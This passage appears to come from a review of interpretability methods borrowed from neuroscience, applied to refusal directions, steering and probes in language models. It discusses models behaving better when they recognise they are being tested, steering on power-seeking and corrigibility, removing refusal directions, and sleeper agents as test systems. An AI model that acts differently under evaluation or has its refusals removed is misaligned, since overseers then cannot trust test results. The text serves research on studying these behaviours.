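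The other candidate was uncertainty between two days. For sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activations mostly stayed in line with one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the loop as the uncertainty grew. With an even split, they were 21–27% closer to the centre than when the day was certain. The model therefore produces some activations inside the loop without steering, so an activation that leaves a fitted curve hasn't necessarily left the region the model uses. This complicates the argument against straight steering.

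Weekdays are separate categories, so they may be more likely than other concepts to form separate states. Gupta and colleagues suggest testing colour, which varies continuously. They also acknowledge that low sensitivity to small changes, which they used as a sign of a normal activation, may not be reliable.

### Tests on safety behaviours

Nobody seems to have fitted a curve to a model's representations of refusal or honesty and steered along it. Wurgaft and colleagues name refusal and sycophancy as subjects for future work. They note that their method relied on concepts with a known order, such as the days of the week, and on outputs that were themselves values of the concept. Refusal meets neither condition, because there is no agreed scale of requests from least to most refusable and a refusal can take many forms.

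Steering along a curve is also less useful for refusal, which is close to a yes-or-no choice. In the models that Wang and colleagues tested, a single direction was enough to control refusals that result from safety training. If a researcher only wants to move a model from compliance to refusal, the path doesn't matter, because a straight vector between the two average activations ends in the same place as a curved path.

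Some methods control refusal by moving activations along curves chosen in advance. *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* (2026) describes a family of methods that rotate an activation towards or away from a refusal direction. Rotation keeps the activation's length constant, so it moves over a sphere and doesn't become unusually long or short. But no one found this spherical shape in the model's responses to harmful requests.

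*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest test on safety behaviours. It uses kernel PCA, which applies PCA to products of an activation's components as well as the components themselves. The method steers in a straight line in the space of these new features, then finds an activation that approximately matches the result, so the activation itself follows a curved path. The paper tests two small models on multiple-choice questions about four behaviours, including *corrigibility*, the willingness to accept correction from people. The table gives the largest increase, in percentage points, in the probability of choosing the answer that matched the behaviour.

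| Model and steering | Self-awareness | Wealth-seeking | Power-seeking | Corrigibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, straight | 14 | 15 | 16 | 21 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, curved | 24 | 28 | 47 | 17 |
| Phi-3.5 mini, straight | 0.6 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| Phi-3.5 mini, curved | 25.4 | 6.7 | 14.9 | 93.4 |

Curved steering had the larger effect in seven of the eight comparisons. But straight steering barely affected Phi-3.5 on any of the four behaviours, so the vectors may have been too weak. A fairer comparison would use steering strengths that produce equal side effects, as Sadeghi and Becker did for probes and steering directions. Multiple-choice answers are also a limited test of whether a model seeks power.

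Curved steering's advantage disappeared when the models wrote freely. In the closest thing to a test on persona, Raval and colleagues steered the models towards humour, rudeness, excitement and sadness, and had another model score the replies. Straight steering did better in four of the eight comparisons and curved steering in three, with one tie. On Llama, straight steering raised the rudeness score by 85.7 points out of 100, and curved steering by only 26.1.

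They attribute the successes to curvature in activation space, but their measurement doesn't establish that curvature. They trained a network to compress activations into a few coordinates. Then, for pairs of points, they divided the distance along the learned surface by the straight-line distance between the coordinates, and took ratios other than 1 as evidence against a flat geometry. But the first distance is in units of the activations and the second is in units of the compressed coordinates. If the network doubled every coordinate when it reconstructed the activations, the ratio would be 2 everywhere on a flat surface. If it stretched one coordinate more than another, the ratio would also vary between pairs without any curvature.

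### Evaluation awareness as a target

*Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, matters for safety because the model might behave better during a test than in ordinary use. *Belief manifolds and how to steer along them* proposes looking for a curve that represents how strongly a model believes it is being tested, then steering along it to reduce that belief without affecting its other beliefs. The post notes that researchers have already applied steering along a straight line to evaluation awareness, but it reports no experiment with a curve.

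Evaluation awareness suits the method better than refusal does, because a model's belief that it is being tested can vary in strength. It is still much harder to study than the lists of numbers used by Sarfati and colleagues, who knew the true mean of every list, because nobody knows how strongly a model should suspect a test from a given prompt. A researcher could vary the number of clues in otherwise similar prompts and ask the model how likely it is that the conversation is a test. But the model's answer might not match its internal estimate, and the activations might track the clues themselves, such as an artificial scenario or a multiple-choice format, rather than the belief.

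The weekday results also suggest that a model's activations need not follow an arc as its belief shifts between two alternatives. A model might represent "test" and "ordinary use" as two separate states, with uncertainty moving the activation closer to their midpoint. Steering in a straight line would then be adequate. A researcher could fit a straight path and a curved path using some types of test and compare them on others, steering early enough for later layers to process the change. The curved path would be worth the extra effort if it disturbed the model's other answers less than the straight one for the same reduction in evaluation awareness.

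## What the cases share and where the borrowed methods fail

The table compares one main study for each of the eight ways of applying population geometry to language models. In a causal test, the researchers change a model's activations and measure the effect on its output.

| Study | Method | Behaviour | Causal test | Main control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Steering dimensionality | Refusal | Yes | Three ways of extracting directions | One direction was enough to control safety refusals |
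| Joad and colleagues | Similarity between directions | Eleven kinds of refusal | Yes | Repeated samples of each kind | Different directions had similar effects on refusal rates |
| Llorente-Saguer | Angle from ordinary prompts | Harmful prompts | No | Harmless prompts that sound aggressive | Near-perfect detection, which mostly disappeared in a follow-up without final punctuation |
| Chun and colleagues | Manifold capacity | Logic and eligibility problems | No | Probes on the same activations | Values were most separable around the time the model needed them |
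| Cho and colleagues | Subspace fitted to labels | Correct and incorrect answers | Yes | Random directions | Most of the signal lay along one direction, which depended on the question set |
| Yuan and colleagues | Stability of answers | Recommending deception | Partly | The same disturbances applied to honest answers | Reasoning increased honesty, with little evidence of a geometric cause |
| Sadeghi and Becker | Maps between models | Truthfulness and sentiment | Yes | Random directions with equal side effects | Probes transferred better than steering directions |
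| Wurgaft and colleagues | Steering along a curve | Weekdays and other ordered concepts | Yes | Straight paths between the same points | Curved paths gave more natural outputs along the way |

Only four of these studies concern refusal, deception or harm directly. The labels in the two on truth come from an answer key, so they don't separate lies from mistakes. All the studies of activations used models with 30 billion parameters or fewer, much smaller than the leading commercial models.

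When a result didn't hold up, the reason was often an incidental difference between two groups of examples. For instance, harmful prompts ended in full stops, honest answers were more common than deceptive ones, or only one group of prompts contained an instruction to play a role. Steering doesn't rule out such explanations, because a direction that represents role-play can also change a model's replies. Distances, dimensions and directions describe how two groups of activations differ, but finding out why they differ requires a separate experiment.

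### Complete recordings and exact repeats

Many of the neuroscientists' statistical tools compensate for partial and noisy recordings. Electrodes pick up a tiny fraction of the neurons in the motor cortex, and the same movement produces different activity each time. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers can record every weight and activation of a neural network and replicate experiments easily. Researchers studying language models therefore don't need to correct for missing neurons. They also don't need to average over repeated trials, because running the same prompt through the same model again gives the same activations.

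Some corrections can mislead. Neuroscientists often measure how well one person's brain activity predicts another's and treat the result as a "noise ceiling", the best score that any model of the brain could achieve. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) object in *Representation biases* that some of the unpredicted activity may be an important part of the computation, which the two people represent in incompatible ways. Language models have no measurement noise, so any disagreement between two models' responses to the same prompts is real.

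Both the prompts and the models are still samples. Estimates of dimension need correcting when there are few prompts, and repeating a model's run exactly provides no evidence about other models. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, compared nine training runs of each of four small models, with each model's runs differing only in their random starting point. Attention heads that attend to the previous token emerged at a similar stage of training in every run, but their position in the network varied more. A refusal direction from a released model comes from a single training run, so it is comparable to a finding from one animal.

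Interventions are also much easier in a language model, where steering takes a few lines of code. Neuroscientists can rarely change the activity of a whole population of neurons in a controlled way, so a careful description is often the best evidence they can get. A study that describes a pattern in a model's activations without testing its effect therefore deserves less weight than a similar study of a brain.

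### Components with very large values

A few components of an activation can be far larger than the rest. In one layer, Zolfaghari found dominant components that were typically about 300 times larger than the others.

Such components can dominate the measurements. Suppose 4,095 components vary independently, each with a variance of 1. The participation ratio is 4,095. Adding one more component with a variance of 10,000 reduces it to about 2:

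$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{(10{,}000 + 4{,}095)^2}{10{,}000^2 + 4{,}095} \approx 2$$

The new component also accounts for 71% of the average squared distance between two prompts, so a table of distances would mostly reflect that component. A large component that barely varies instead makes the activations for all prompts point in a similar direction. Subtracting the average activation fixes this, but it doesn't stop a component that varies a lot from dominating the distances.

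*Risk and Refusal* (2026), a study of how models respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts, deals with this by leaving out the five largest components at each layer when computing the refusal direction and when projecting activations onto it. It doesn't change those components while the model runs. Another option is to divide each component by its standard deviation, but this gives components that contain mostly noise as much weight as the others. Either choice could discard information that the model uses, so it makes sense to report results with and without the adjustment.

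Overall scale also differs between models. Sadeghi and Becker found that the average variance of a component within a group of texts was about 0.01 in Llama and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma. Noise with a variance of 1 would be far larger than this variation in Llama and negligible in Gemma. They therefore set the strength of their covariance adjustment relative to each model's variance.

### Categories that the experimenter defines

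When a monkey reaches for an object, researchers can measure its hand's position and velocity at every instant, but they have no such independent measure of harm. A contrast set reflects what its creators considered harmful, and people disagree about many cases. There is also no reason to expect harm to vary smoothly along a curve, as the speed of a movement might.

A direction that researchers call "harm" may represent something broader. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) examines what information refusal depends on in four models. It concludes that refusal depends on harm in two of them, with causal evidence for OLMo but only correlational evidence for gpt-oss. In a third model, refusal depends on moral content in general, and the result for the fourth is unclear. The paper also reports that adding a harm direction reversed 33% of Qwen 2.5 14B's judgements and 23%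 of Llama 3.1 8B's. The direction therefore affects judgement, but a direction for general moral wrongness might have the same effect.

The choice of layer can also affect the result. Layers aren't moments in time, and a given layer may not correspond to the same stage of processing for every prompt. Comparing prompts at one fixed layer could therefore hide a representation they share, as may have happened with Ivanova's Bashkir prompts.

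### Why similar models agree

When two animals have similar neural activity, neuroscientists may infer that the task or the brain's wiring constrains that activity. Agreement between language models is harder to interpret because they learn from much of the same text. Two models may place weapons requests close together only because people write about weapons in similar ways.

*The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025) shows that people and models can agree because of a property the researchers had not planned for. People chose the odd one out from sets of words, and the researchers compared the resulting table of similarities with tables from language models and simpler word embeddings. They controlled for word frequency, length and spelling when choosing the words, but traced the agreement to concreteness, how far a word refers to something tangible. People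 and models might likewise appear to share a concept of harm because both separate vivid violence from abstract offences such as fraud.

*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) proposes counterfactual RSA to test which properties of the stimuli support agreement between models. It also measures agreement separately for pairs of stimuli at different distances. Two models might both represent weapons requests as unlike cooking questions but differ in which weapons requests they represent as most alike. A single correlation across all pairs could hide that difference, which may matter for over-refusal because the model has to distinguish between similar requests.

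### Lessons from a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested neuroscientists' methods on a system that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip with 3,510 transistors used in the Apple I and other early computers, and treated three video games as its behaviours.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" removed transistors one at a time from a simulated processor and checked whether each of three video games would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 were necessary for only one or two games. These transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that a particular game happens to need, so calling one a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be misleading.

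Jonas and Kording also reduced the activity of all the transistors to six dimensions. Some of these closely matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real, but finding them reveals little about how the chip carries out instructions.

A refusal direction could be misinterpreted in the same way as the Donkey Kong transistor. Removing it may stop refusals because the direction is part of a more general mechanism, such as one for disagreeing or apologising. Jonas and Kording suggest that removing parts would be more informative if each task required only one operation. A researcher could check whether removing the direction also changes how the model disagrees with a false statement or apologises for an error.

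The comparison is limited because engineers designed the chip, whereas a language model learns its internal structure from data. Jonas and Kording also simulated only the start of each game and used linear dimensionality reduction, and they acknowledge that both choices restricted what they could find. Finally, researchers can strengthen, weaken or reverse a direction by any amount, which allows more varied experiments than removing a transistor.

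One recommended check is to test the methods on systems where the answer is already known. For language models, sleeper agents can serve as such a test because their behaviour was planted deliberately, although planted behaviour may be unusually easy to detect.

### What a decoder can find

In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) criticise what they call the *decoder's dictum*, the inference that if a classifier can decode information from neural activity, this is strong evidence that the activity represents that information. The usual defence is that a linear classifier resembles a downstream neuron, so the brain could probably use whatever the classifier finds.

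Ritchie and colleagues reply that even linear classifiers are "greedy", because they use any difference between conditions, whether or not the brain does. In one set of brain scans, classifiers identified visual motion with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex but only 65% from V5/MT+, an area that specialises in motion. Classifiers can also miss information that a region represents. In monkeys, they couldn't identify faces from scans of certain regions, although single-neuron recordings showed that those regions strongly represent identity.

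Even when information decoded from a brain region predicts behaviour, the brain may not use that information to make decisions. The information may only correlate with what the brain does use.

The problem is worse for language models because their activations have so many components. With 200 prompts in 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can almost always separate two groups of prompts with a flat boundary, even if the labels were assigned at random. Testing the probe on new prompts shows whether it generalizes. But if harmful and harmless prompts differ in wording in both the training and test sets, the probe can succeed without detecting harm. Maskey and colleagues acknowledge that their harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets and used different vocabulary, so they added a test that copies activations from one run of the model into another.

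Manifold capacity is a stricter measure than probe accuracy, but only an intervention can establish whether the model uses the information.

### Strong and weak features

The variance a property explains in a network can differ greatly from the property's importance. Lampinen and colleagues describe a small network that learned to compute two yes-or-no properties of its input, one easy and one hard. It computed both perfectly on new inputs and used the same kind of linear classification for each in its last step. But in the layer before the output, the easy property explained more than 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%.

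The gap arises partly because the network learns the easy property first, and training it on the hard property first narrowed the gap. A hard property can also have several representations that no linear map can convert into one another, which spreads its variance over more dimensions.

In RSA, this imbalance made a network that computed both properties look very similar to one that computed only the easy property. Networks trained only on the hard property didn't look especially similar even to each other. If it is easier for a language model to represent a dangerous topic than to compute whether a request is actually harmful, comparisons between models might mostly reflect topic.

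Lampinen and colleagues doubt that a new measure would solve this problem. A measure that ignored variance would give noise as much weight as meaningful features. Labelled contrast sets help only with properties the researcher thinks to look for.

They also identify two limits to causal tests. Researchers usually choose what to intervene on with the same biased tools, so they may never test a weakly represented feature. A strong intervention on one feature can also overwhelm the others and make that feature look like the only mechanism. Steering could have this effect in studies of refusal, since the backdoor-removal experiments suggested that several directions contribute to refusal.

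Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on encrypted data without decrypting it, is an extreme example of how a system can use information that no simple probe could read. But it is generally too slow for practical use, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that such practical constraints may push neural networks towards simpler representations. They still consider representational analysis useful because the features it finds most easily often affect behaviour, but they object to assuming that those features give a complete account.

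### From causal relevance to causal role

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) separate the questions researchers need to answer to get from an observation to an explanation. After finding information in a model, researchers need to establish whether the model uses it, what role the relevant component plays and how that component works with others. Every answer also depends on how it was measured. For example, the dimensionality of the probes changed with the training algorithm.

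Knowing that a component affects a behaviour doesn't reveal the component's role. In zebra finches, temporarily silencing one brain region disrupts singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to that region recover. The sudden silencing also disrupts downstream circuits, so the effect on singing doesn't show what the region itself does. In language models, later components can partly compensate when a researcher removes an attention head, by an amount that depends on the input.

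Steering shows that a direction affects refusal, but not whether it helps the model detect harm, decide whether to comply or choose the words of its reply. If it helps detect harm, removing it should change the model's answers about whether a request is harmful. If it contributes only to the decision, removing it should leave those answers unchanged but make the model more likely to carry out harmful requests, through tools as well as in words. If it affects only the wording, the model may stop apologising but still not help.

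Hu and colleagues describe a mouse experiment that shows how to study several components together. When researchers briefly silenced a movement-planning area in one half of the brain, its activity quickly recovered, but when they silenced the area in both halves, it didn't recover by the end of the planning period. The two halves can therefore partly compensate for each other. Researchers could similarly remove two candidate refusal directions, separately and together. If refusal survived the loss of either direction but not both, the two would be at least partly redundant.

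The main reason to be more optimistic about language models is that they allow many more controlled interventions than brains usually do. Researchers can repeat the same prompt with a single change to the activations and attribute any difference in the next-token probabilities to that change. They still have to choose a change that distinguishes between competing explanations.

### Five checks

Five checks would catch many of these failures:

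- The harmful and harmless prompts should match in topic, length, wording and punctuation, since changing the harmless set alone can reverse a detector's result. This is hard to achieve even with matched groups like those of Son and colleagues, whose instructions for writing controls favoured institutions.
- The direction under study should outperform many random directions. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) compares steering along directions for particular kinds of harm with five random controls, and repeats the main tests on a second set of 100 prompts with consistent results. In any single comparison, a direction no better than random would still beat all five controls one time in six, so more controls would be better.
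- Some kinds of harm should be absent from the data used to find the direction. *Risk and Refusal* excludes prompts about suicide and self-harm when computing its refusal direction, then tests whether the direction predicts refusals to people who disclose suicidal thoughts. *harmfulness directions in olmo*, a post on LessWrong, computes separate directions for categories such as violence, privacy and financial crime, and tests them both on similar data and on different data.
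- The result should hold with more than one estimator. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) measures how well directions reproduce. For English, the agreement across four models was 0.46 to 0.79 for mean differences and only 0.14 to 0.37 for probe weights, although the researchers had chosen layers that favoured the mean difference. Estimators that share a bias can agree and still be wrong, so it helps to choose ones with different assumptions.
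- A causal test should both add and remove the direction, and compare its effect with that of other directions at equal side effects. Because the best probe is often a poor steering direction, a failure to steer with a probe doesn't prove that the model ignores the information. The researchers should also predict in advance which other behaviours will change and which will stay the same.
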